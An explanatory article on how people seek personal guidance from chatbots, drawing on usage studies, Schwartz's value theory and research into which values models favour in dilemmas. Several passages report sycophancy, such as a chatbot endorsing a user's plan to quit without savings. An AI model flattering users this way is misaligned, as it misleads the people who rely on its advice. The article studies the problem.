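# Chatbots as tutors, therapists and companions: value conflicts in their advice and the risks to children and patients

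## How people use chatbots for personal guidance

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have taken to asking chatbots about their health, work, relationships, money and schoolwork, and about what to do when they feel low. They ask some of these questions to find facts and the rest to get personal guidance, meaning a view on what they should do in their own lives. Teachers, doctors, therapists and friends have always given such guidance, and each role has its own customs about when to speak plainly, when to comfort and when to send someone to a person who knows more. A chatbot may fill all of these roles in one conversation, so its developer must decide which customs it should follow.

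A woman might tell a chatbot that her manager is making her miserable and her savings would last two months, then ask whether she should resign tomorrow. The chatbot could advise her to stay until she has another offer, which protects her from debt but prolongs something that may be harming her health. It could support her wish to leave, which respects her judgement about her own life and would probably please her, but relies on one side of the story. Or it could ask her questions without giving a view, which leaves the decision to her but doesn't give her the help she asked for. More facts, such as a partner's income or what exactly the manager does, would narrow the choice but not settle it, because only she can say how much risk of debt she would accept for a month of relief.

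A choice like this is a value conflict, because each option means giving up one good thing for another. Some answers are still plainly bad. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a similar case as an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. In the example, the chatbot replies that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

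### How an answer arises

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It builds an answer one piece at a time, using all the text so far to estimate the next piece. The software usually picks among the likely pieces partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

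A model first learns from text that contains every sort of advice about quitting a job, and after this stage alone it might continue the woman's message in any of those ways. Developers therefore use preference training to adjust the model towards answers that human or automated raters score higher. For relationship guidance, for example, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented scenarios. A second copy of Claude then graded how well the replies followed the company's published rules on how the model should act and weigh competing aims.

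The company running the chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user writes anything. A homework-help company may tell the model to give hints instead of solutions. A company that sells companionship may give it a name and a flirtatious manner. Users do not normally see these instructions.

The last influence on a chatbot's answer is the conversation so far. Each time the model replies, it takes in the earlier messages, including its own, and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic uses this tendency to test new models. It gives a new model part of a real conversation in which an older model flattered the user, presents the older model's replies as the new model's own, and checks whether the new model changes course. The company compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. Similarly, twenty messages about a cruel manager will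 affect the answer to the twenty-first. Some products also store facts about the user and supply them in later conversations, which is called personalisation.

### Assistants, companions and therapy products

Three kinds of chatbot give personal guidance. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini, is meant for any kind of task. A companion chatbot is mainly for friendship, romance or ongoing company. A therapy chatbot is designed to deliver psychological treatment or exercises.

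People seek support and companionship even from chatbots that were not designed to provide it. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that users discussed persistent loneliness and existential dread with Claude, which the company did not design for emotional support. Longer conversations that began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. So most of what the survey's title calls companionship takes place on general-purpose assistants.

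Evidence about one chatbot may not apply to another. Anthropic expects that platforms built for roleplay, companionship, medical advice or therapy may show very different patterns from Claude's. Developers also replace their models often, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

### Trials and effect sizes

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire on recent symptoms of depression. Mental health accounted for an average of 5.7% of conversations among the 195 people who scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms, compared with 3.1% among the other 571.

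Whether a gap of 2.6 percentage points is large depends on how much individuals differ anyway. The effect size d expresses this: it is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. Here d was 0.36, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If both groups followed a bell curve, a person picked at random from the higher-scoring group would have the larger share about 60% of the time, against 50% for no difference at all and about 71% for a d of 0.8. (The real shares cannot follow a bell curve, since they average a few per cent, spread by 7 points and never fall below zero. The 60% is a feel for the size and no more.)

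The comparison doesn't establish the cause. Low mood may lead people to use ChatGPT, long nights with ChatGPT may worsen mood, or insomnia may cause both. Researchers usually address this problem with a randomised trial, in which they assign people to conditions by chance, for instance half to daily chats and half to none. With enough people, the groups will be alike in other respects, so later differences can be attributed to the conditions. However, volunteers following instructions for a few weeks may not behave as they would at home. Researchers can count what people ask chatbots without running a trial, but they have to decide what to count.

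### What the companies' records show

Anthropic's 2026 study provides the fullest count of requests for guidance. The company took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out the conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". Excluding requests for facts or general opinions left 37,657 conversations, or roughly 6% of the filtered sample.

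Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, career questions 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Most of the rest concerned personal development, the law, parenting, ethics or spirituality. The study's main concern was sycophancy, which appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations.

In 22% of cases the user mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is surely higher, since users don't always tell the chatbot whom else they have asked. Other users told Claude that they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic does not give a share for them, but in a West Health-Gallup survey, 14% of US adults who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit (HealthDay, 2026). A chatbot's answer may be the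 only opinion that someone without a doctor gets, while someone who sees a doctor next week can treat it as one of several. Transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked if there had been no chatbot.

Two earlier studies of company records, Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), found much lower figures. OpenAI researchers and academic economists wrote the second, which sampled about 1.1 million conversations, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard.

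| Study | Period | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | March and April 2026 | Conversations, filtered for unique users | User asks what to do in their own life, on any topic | About 6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6 to 18 April 2025 | Conversations | Personal exchange that springs from an emotional or psychological need | 2.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages | Topic is relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |

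### Why the shares differ

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. A man who asks whether to change the dose of a medicine is seeking guidance by the 2026 definition. The 2025 study would most likely exclude his question, because Anthropic deliberately left out requests for medical information, according to *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). In the ChatGPT study, it would fall under "practical guidance", a category that holds 28.3% of all messages and also includes tutoring, how-to questions and creative ideas. The 1.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how much advice people seek from ChatGPT.

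A rough calculation supports this reading. Without health and finance, Anthropic's 6% falls to about 3.7% of conversations, close to the 2.9% of a year earlier. The comparison is loose, because some health questions are emotional and the users had changed in the meantime, but it suggests that behaviour differed less between the two studies than the headline figures imply. The 2025 figure also includes conversations that are not requests for guidance, such as companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay, though these together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

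The measured share of personal guidance also depends on whether a study counts conversations, messages or users. Suppose someone has ten conversations in a week, nine with four messages each and one, about a breakup, with 36. The breakup accounts for a tenth of the conversations but half of the messages. If the long conversations are about computer code instead, guidance makes up a smaller share of messages than of conversations. Filtering for unique users gives someone who opens Claude fifty times a day the same weight as someone who opens it once a month.

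The figures also depend on a language model to sort the conversations, because a million are too many for people to read, and the model makes mistakes. When Anthropic had people label 100 conversations for the 2025 study, their labels for the type of conversation agreed with Claude's 84.3% of the time. Even a small error rate is serious for a rare category. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, that alone would add almost a full percentage point to a share of 2.9%.

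Differences between the two products' users seem a weaker explanation. The vast majority of Claude's use in 2025 was for work, while more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. That would suggest a larger share of personal talk on ChatGPT, but its share is smaller.

All these records leave some people out. Claude is open only to adults. OpenAI's data exclude users who declare an age under 18 and users who have opted out of having their chats used for training (OpenAI, 2026). People with painful things to discuss may opt out more often. OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, still counts messages and sorts them by purpose into asking, doing and expressing. "Asking" includes requests for both information and advice, so a question about a bad manager is grouped with one about the boiling point of ethanol.

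Tutoring made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, or more than 260 million a day. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, but at the same total that is still nearly 50 million a day. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

### What surveys of adults add

Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots for personal guidance, whereas company records measure traffic. The best 2026 survey of adults comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 US adults questioned in February, of whom 49% said they use chatbots. One in five of those users (10% of all adults) said they ever use a chatbot "for emotional support or advice", and 8% (4% of all adults) said they use one for companionship. A chart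 from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that adults under 30 were twice as likely as adults overall to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, because a respondent who had asked ChatGPT about a job offer might count that as "advice" or might think the question covered only emotional matters.

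Other surveys produce higher numbers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026, but it counted anyone who used AI for at least one of seven purposes, which ranged from romantic chat and easing loneliness to simple amusement. Estimates of basic use also vary. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), from the same centre, found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. That is well above the 49% who ever use one in Pew's survey, although weekly users should be the smaller group. Three months of growth between the surveys can hardly explain the difference. Question wording and who agrees to take part are likelier reasons, so a gap of a few points between pollsters is weak evidence of a real difference in use.

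The figures of one user in five and one message in fifty can both be right, because people who write to a chatbot about their feelings may do so in only a small share of their messages. Suppose 100 users each send 200 messages in a month, or 20,000 in all. Twenty of them have a bad week and each send 20 messages about how they feel. A poll asking whether users ever do this would find 20%, but in the company's records for the same users, these messages would be 400 out of 20,000, or 2%. These results are close to Pew's figure for chatbot users and OpenAI's 1.9% of messages.

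Survey figures and shares of traffic also differ when researchers have both for the same group. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, obtained the full ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users in five countries and also gave them a questionnaire. In the questionnaire, 45% named medical advice among their main uses. Health was the most common topic in their histories, at 10.1%. Similarly, in the depression study by Sehgal and colleagues, even participants with at least moderate symptoms had about 94% of their conversations about something other than mental health. The survey figure is the relevant one for estimating how many people a chatbot's bad advice might affect in a hard moment, while the share of traffic better describes a typical exchange.

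Personal use appears to be growing, whichever measure is used. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of mental health topics was 19% higher with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, than with the earliest model in their data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked posts in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where mentions of using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Forum posts are a poor guide to how common a use is, because people post about what seems worth telling rather than routine uses such as checking spelling. They are better evidence of a trend, provided that what people consider worth telling has stayed roughly the same.

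## The dilemmas people bring and the values that clash in them

A quarter of guidance requests concern careers, but people find those decisions hard for different reasons. One person may hesitate over a job offer because the new firm could fail, another because taking it would mean moving away from a sick parent. To compare such cases, researchers restate each dilemma as a conflict between named values. They list the options and give a short name to the good each one would do. The first person's dilemma might become a conflict between growth and security, and the second's a conflict between achievement and care for family. Some researchers take the names from a fixed list, while others derive them from the dilemmas.

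### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used fixed list of values. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. The theory arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives. Power and achievement, for instance, both concern social esteem. The further apart two values are, the more their motives conflict. The circle divides into four broad groups, which form two opposed pairs.

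| Group | Main values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to one), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

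The tenth value, hedonism, or pleasure for oneself, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

Values on opposite sides tend to conflict because an action that serves one often harms the other. Someone who works late every evening to win a promotion has less time for a friend who needs help. People do pursue competing values, but through different acts and at different times (Schwartz, 2022). The same person could work late on weekdays and see the friend on Sundays. A dilemma arises when a single decision affects both values, such as whether to accept the promotion if it means moving to another country.

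Schwartz reports this pattern of oppositions in samples from 67 nations, although people differ widely in which values they put first. Researchers in 18 countries added local values they thought the list lacked, and these fitted into the existing ten. A later version of the theory splits the ten into 19 narrower values but keeps the circle and the four groups.

The theory describes tendencies, so we can't use it to determine what is at stake in a particular case. Some hard choices involve only one of the values on the list. For example, someone deciding whether to tell a friend a painful truth or spare her feelings may be acting out of benevolence either way.

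### Values drawn from Reddit posts

A fixed list of values may also miss things that people care about. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies values directly from 5,728 dilemmas on four Reddit advice forums. The researchers mapped these values so that they could test which ones language models favor when they conflict.

The dilemmas came from a dataset that Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) built for *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*. They collected Reddit posts of 500 to 2,500 characters and used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to pick out those about a choice between exactly two options. GPT-3.5 also wrote three benefits and three drawbacks for each option.

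In one of these posts, a user of a women's advice forum was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the post, the two options and the lists of benefits and drawbacks, and prompted it to name the most dominant value behind each option in one to four words. It returned "Fulfillment" for moving and "Stability" for staying. In Schwartz's terms, this is roughly a conflict between openness to change and conservation.

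The same move could involve a different conflict in other circumstances. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, describe someone who has an offer of a better-paid job in another city but whose partner prefers to stay. This conflict is mainly between personal advancement (self-enhancement) and commitment to another person (self-transcendence). If the Reddit user also had a partner in the small town, staying would serve both stability and the relationship, but GPT-4o would still have had to choose one of the two.

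Across all the posts, GPT-4o produced 2,288 different value names. Chen and colleagues grouped names with similar meanings, using a program that converts each name into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to names with similar meanings. GPT-4o named each group, and the researchers then combined the groups into broader ones in the same way. For example, "Perseverance in Love" went into "Loyalty in Relationship", then into "Commitment" and finally into "Benevolence & Connection".

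The researchers decided in advance to finish with four groups after three rounds. Their formula cuts the number of names to about 12% in each round (the cube root of 4/2,288), which would give about 276 groups, then 33, then 4. The published map has 175 groups after the first round, presumably because the researchers merged groups with nearly identical names. The final four are Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection.

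These closely match Schwartz's four groups, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that their map is sound. The match is weaker support than it first appears, because they chose the number four themselves and GPT-4o, which named the groups, was almost certainly trained on text about Schwartz's theory. The map probably adds more at the middle level, where its 33 values include respect, connection and commitment, which are closer to the words people use about their own lives.

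### Which values clash where

Chen and colleagues counted how often each pair of middle-level values appeared on the two sides of a dilemma.

| Forum | Dilemmas | Three most frequent clashes |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskWomenAdvice | 3,095 | Security–respect, security–connection, security–commitment |
| r/CareerAdvice | 1,760 | Stability–growth, security–self-actualisation, stability–self-actualisation |
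| r/FriendshipAdvice | 484 | Security–connection, security–respect, security–commitment |
| r/AskMenAdvice | 389 | Security–respect, security–connection, security–growth |

The clash between security and commitment ranked fourth in the men's forum, so the three personal forums look much alike. In career advice, the clash between security and growth ranked fifth, behind several similar clashes.

The word "security" probably covers different things in these forums. Chen and colleagues' broad category includes both predictability and the protection of personal well-being. Someone deciding whether to drop a friend who keeps letting them down may want to avoid being hurt again, while someone hesitating to leave a dull job is more likely to be thinking of a steady income. A chatbot that favoured "security" would advise the first person to distance themselves from the friend and the second to keep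 the job.

The fourth most frequent clash in the women's forum was between security and stability. Both belong to the same broad group, so this clash disappears when the map is reduced to four values. It could still be serious, since leaving a frightening partner may make someone safer but break up a settled household. The women's forum also had the widest mix of clashes. It had eight times as many posts as the men's forum, which gives unusual pairs more chances to appear, but Chen and colleagues still found the difference when they repeatedly resampled the posts to check for this effect.

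The value clashes that researchers find depend on which forums and labels they choose. Bhatia and colleagues scored dilemmas on 207 attributes taken from earlier psychological research. In r/Advice, a large general forum, the most common trade-off outside sex and romance was between family closeness and financial prudence. No clash of that kind is among the top five in any of the forums Chen and colleagues studied. Chen and colleagues left out r/Advice because they wanted forums with a clear theme, and a choice between work and family doesn't fit neatly into career advice or friendship advice.

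### Problems with the method

People who post on Reddit may bring different dilemmas from people who use chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues compared the Reddit posts with 1,491 dilemmas from 497 American adults, sampled to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The frequencies of attributes in r/Advice and in the survey had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Chen and colleagues left out r/Advice, and the four forums they used matched the survey only moderately.

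The posts also end in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, so almost none of the posters could have asked it first. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean towards difficult, high-stakes decisions. Someone may well ask a chatbot about a minor quarrel they would never write up for a forum, or tell it something too embarrassing to post.

A second problem is that a model does the labelling. In Chen and colleagues' study, two authors checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels, and both accepted 92% of them. But they could see each label and GPT-4o's reasons for it, and accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing one unaided.

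In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026), two people independently assigned one of Schwartz's ten values to each of 1,000 short Russian texts that two models had already labelled. At least one person chose the models' label for 95% of the texts, but the two people agreed with each other on only 62.4%. People can therefore disagree a good deal about which value matters most even when the approval rate is high, as it was for GPT-4o.

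Chetvergov and colleagues then tested 20 other model runs, which gave the reference label 68.3% of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a neighbouring value on the circle, and in only 6.4% it chose an opposite one. Many of these errors would not affect a study that uses only the four broad groups. But the models also tended to mistake security for power, a neighbouring value in another group, and that error would still matter. For example, a mother who hides the car keys from her drunk son might appear to be seeking control rather than keeping him safe.

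Restricting a dilemma to two options leaves out other possibilities, but Bhatia and colleagues argue that people usually end up choosing between their two best options anyway. This may be true of someone who has thought for weeks before posting. A person who asks a chatbot earlier might benefit most from a third option, such as renting a room in the city for three months before giving up the house in the small town. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) turns 3,000 Reddit advice posts into 15,000 questions with four possible actions each, but every action stands for one of Schwartz's values and excludes the other three actions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) uses 307 dilemmas to study options outside the original pair.

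### Conflicts in real chatbot conversations

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how often people bring value conflicts to a chatbot. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took 10,000 English opening messages from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024 (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026). GPT-4o-mini identified the messages that asked for personal advice and rated each of Schwartz's 19 values as absent, somewhat relevant or central. They counted a conflict when at least two central values came from different broad groups.

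Of the 10,000 messages, 92 (0.92%) were requests for advice. Of these requests, 23 (25%) contained a conflict, or about one in every 435 messages.

The 95% confidence interval for the 25% is 17.3% to 34.7%, or 16 to 32 of the 92 requests. The interval is this wide because the estimate is based on 92 requests rather than 10,000 messages. The standard error is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75/92, or about 4.5 percentage points, and the interval extends about twice that far in each direction. Halving its width would take four times as many requests, which would require about 40,000 messages.

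The interval accounts only for sampling error. If just 1% of the 9,908 messages that GPT-4o-mini did not classify as advice requests were actually requests, the total would rise from 92 to 191. The definition of a conflict also causes errors in both directions. Openness to change and self-transcendence are next to each other on the circle, so a student who wants to travel and do volunteer work could count as having a conflict even if one trip would satisfy both wishes. The choice between telling a friend the truth and sparing her feelings might not count, because both sides fall under benevolence.

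Opening messages also reveal less than whole conversations. Someone may start by asking for help with a resignation letter and mention their debts or a sick child only several messages later. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left out conflicts that emerge later, as well as those in requests for information or help with a task, and they describe their estimate as conservative. That is reasonable for the total number of conflicts, but the 25% could rise or fall, since whole conversations would also reveal more advice requests that contain no conflict. Anthropic found a much higher share of guidance requests on Claude, about 6%, perhaps partly because it read whole conversations, though its definition, users and dates also differed.

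*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) examines 593 chatbot outputs from user conversations and sorts their faults under nine values. One fault is overoptimism, as in "It's never too late!" This identifies what was wrong with the advice, but not which values the user had to choose between. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) starts with 200 dilemmas for which experts, rather than a model, described what good reasoning should consider. In 113 of them, the experts phrased the conflict as "between X and Y", such as between refilling a filter shared with housemates and getting to work on time. These dilemmas come from a test set, so they don't show how often real users face each conflict.

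### Evidence outside English

Studies in other languages often begin with English dilemmas or invented ones. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice in 13 languages, but its 600 questions all come from an English-language forum and were translated into the other 12. A Persian speaker's conflict with a mother-in-law will appear only if an English-speaking poster had a similar one. For *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), researchers gave a model pairs of values and told it to write dilemmas in Chinese that made each conflict irreconcilable. These dilemmas are useful for testing models, but they don't show which conflicts are common in China.

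*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) relies less on a model to interpret the situation. Participants themselves choose and rank the values behind each answer, once for their own view and once for what they think their community would say. GPT-5.4 only assigns the chosen values to Schwartz's ten basic values. This method could record a value that a person holds but would not have expressed in a message.

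*Divination by Prompt* (2026) gives a partial view of how people use chatbots in Chinese. It analyses posts and comments on the social media platform Xiaohongshu about telling fortunes with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. People asked whether a former partner would get in touch or how likely they were to pass an exam, and others asked about health and pregnancy. Many of these topics also appear in English-language records. The study counts topics rather than values, so it cannot show whether someone asking about a former partner was torn between loyalty and self-respect or only wanted to know if the partner would get in touch.

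## How a chatbot comes down on one side of a dilemma

Knowing which values conflict in a dilemma isn't enough to predict which of them a chatbot will favour. The woman who asked whether to resign tomorrow could give two chatbots the same facts and be advised by one to stay and by the other to leave. Developers try to settle part of this in advance by writing down how their models should handle such questions.

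### Published behaviour rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, and OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Long-term welfare is not one of the five values, but harm minimisation includes considering foreseeable consequences, which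 for someone about to resign would include debt.

Under these rules, a chatbot should tell the woman that two months of savings is not much and that it has heard only her side. It should leave the decision to her. But it could follow all these rules and still either advise her to stay or help her plan a quick exit.

The Spec also has a chain of command, which ranks instructions in case they conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order in September 2025 was root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, whereas instructions at any other level override guidelines. A root rule from October 2025 discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and its examples include relationship advice. So a company that builds a companion on an OpenAI model isn't allowed to tell it to talk users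 out of seeing their friends. The October 2026 Spec has an updated chain of command, but no ranking of instructions helps with the woman's question, because nobody has given an instruction about how much debt a month of relief is worth.

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) why it relies on instructions. It doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everybody. That is a reasonable worry, but a model asked an open question about someone's life still has to weigh the considerations somehow.

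Examples in OpenAI's Model Spec could show a chatbot how to resolve a dilemma. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions of the Spec, thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model or a reader what to do in a difficult case (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

Anthropic has written a set of principles for Claude, which it calls a constitution, to guide the model and make its values more transparent. It also trains Claude on these published rules. In the relationship exercise, for example, one copy of Claude graded another's replies against them. The grading copy had to decide which of two replies to an unhappy spouse was more honest or more caring, and those decisions give a general principle its practical meaning.

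Rules describe a developer's aims. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

### Training and hidden instructions

Preference training can give a model a leaning that nobody wrote into the rules. Suppose raters compare thousands of pairs of replies about jobs and slightly more often prefer the one that encourages the person to take a chance, perhaps only because they like its upbeat tone. Training then makes the model more encouraging in general, even towards people whom the raters would have told to wait.

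Poole and Jahanbakhsh produced such a tilt on purpose. For each of Schwartz's 19 values, they collected pairs of replies, one that strongly expressed the value and one that did not. They trained a small add-on for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to make replies of the first kind more likely. They also tried naming the relevant values in the prompt. The two methods improved the advice's fit with a chosen set of values by almost the same amount.

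A user who reads a reply full of warnings about money cannot tell whether the warnings come from the facts of the case, the model's training or a line in the system prompt. Companies can change the system prompt overnight. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI used it to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The change concerned tone, OpenAI announced it, and users could choose another style. But a company could just as easily use the system prompt to tell a model to favour bold decisions.

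In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised further transparency in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for instance through system messages. But another company's career coach can run on the same model with instructions that its users never learn about.

### Counting which values win

Since the rules leave room for judgement and the other influences are hard to see, researchers infer a model's leaning from the choices it makes. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash their 5,728 Reddit dilemmas and made each model choose between the two options in each. They had labelled every option with one of four broad values, so each choice counted as a preference for one value over another.

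The pairwise win rate of value i against value j is:

R(i, j) = dilemmas in which the model picks i over j ÷ dilemmas in which i and j conflict

The global win rate of value i is the plain average of its three pairwise rates, against the other values j, k and l:

R(i) = [R(i, j) + R(i, k) + R(i, l)] ÷ 3

Here is an example with invented counts for growth.

| Growth against | Dilemmas | Model picks growth | Pairwise win rate |
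|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 600 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Benevolence | 180 | 108 | 0.60 |
| Achievement | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |

The global win rate is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70) ÷ 3 = 0.60, but the model picked growth in only 422 of the 800 dilemmas, or 53%. The two figures differ because the formula gives the 20 dilemmas about achievement as much weight as the 600 about security. Equal weighting keeps the most common conflict from dominating the result, but it also makes the result sensitive to a few cases. If the model had picked growth in 10 of the 20 achievement dilemmas instead of 14, the global rate would have dropped to 0.53.

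In the real data, benevolence and connection came last for all three models, and exploration and growth came first. The table shows how far apart the global win rates were.

| Difference in global win rate | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth minus benevolence | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.199 |
| Achievement minus benevolence | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Security minus benevolence | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.137 |
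| Growth minus security | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| Growth minus achievement | 0.049 | 0.013 | 0.049 |

Chance could explain growth's lead over achievement, but not the other differences. Every conflict has one winner, so the four global rates must average 0.5, and the rates can be calculated from the gaps between them. For Gemini, they are roughly 0.58 for growth and 0.38 for benevolence, and for GPT-4o, roughly 0.56 and 0.43. These models therefore favoured growth but still chose benevolence in many dilemmas.

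The gap between growth and benevolence was widest in the friendship forum, at about a third for each model, although that forum supplied only 484 dilemmas. In the women's forum, the gap was between 0.07 and 0.13. All three models also favoured security more often in the women's forum than in the career forum. The models may be more cautious when advising women, or the women's posts may have described more dangerous situations, but the win rates don't show which.

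Language models sometimes favor whichever option comes first, so Chen and colleagues reran the dilemmas with the options reversed. About 92.5% of choices stayed the same. The other 7.5% probably added more noise than bias to the results, unless growth came first unusually often.

A more serious problem is that a win rate above 0.5 is not necessarily a bias. People may post on Reddit when they already suspect they should leave, and a sensible friend might then favour growth as often as the models do. Chen and colleagues report win rates only for models, so their figures show that the models favour growth, but not whether they favour it more often than people do.

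The prompt also told the models to answer only "Option 1" or "Option 2" and to ask no questions, so their answers were hardly advice. A chatbot asked about the manager would normally give reasons, and it might ask about a partner's income or suggest applying for other jobs first. A model that picks "resign" when forced to choose might spend most of a real answer on the risks. The forced choice exposes a preference that a balanced-looking answer could hide, but it doesn't show how much of that preference reaches users. All three models are also from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

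### When the user pulls the other way

Over several messages, a user with firm values may push a chatbot away from the side it favours. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with three open models: Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Another model played the user for ten turns. Each of the ten scenarios set self-direction against security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value, with a system prompt or by altering its internal activity, while the simulated user pushed towards the same value or the opposite one.

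A probe, a simple program that estimates from the model's internal activity how strongly it is expressing a value, scored each reply. Without steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed for one side, the assistant tended to follow the user. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's original leaning won in 39 of 48 comparisons, regardless of whether the user or the steering was pushing for it.

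Winning here means the average score over the ten turns stayed on one side of zero. A user could therefore move the model a long way and still lose if the model started with a strong leaning. The 48 comparisons reuse the same three models and ten scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent tests would.

A chatbot's first reply often did not predict its later ones. In one set of conversations, a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. Qwen's score fell from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 in later turns. The larger Llama model's score fell more slowly, and the smaller one's held steady. Altering the models' internal activity reduced this drift more than the system prompt did, but in some directions it made the text break down into repetition. The user in these conversations was a model instructed to keep pushing, and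 real users may argue less consistently. Nobody has checked the probe's scores for these conversations against human judgement.

The leanings in this study only partly agree with the win rates. The preference for self-direction over security fits Chen and colleagues' finding that growth beat security. But the preference for universalism over power suggests a model that puts others first, whereas Chen and colleagues' models put benevolence last. The tests used different models and methods, and the competing values stood for different things. Many people would reject an option that means dominating others, but an option labelled "achievement" may just mean finishing a degree. Anyone claiming that chatbots favour the self over others therefore needs to specify which self-regarding value they mean.

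### Fitting the answer to the user

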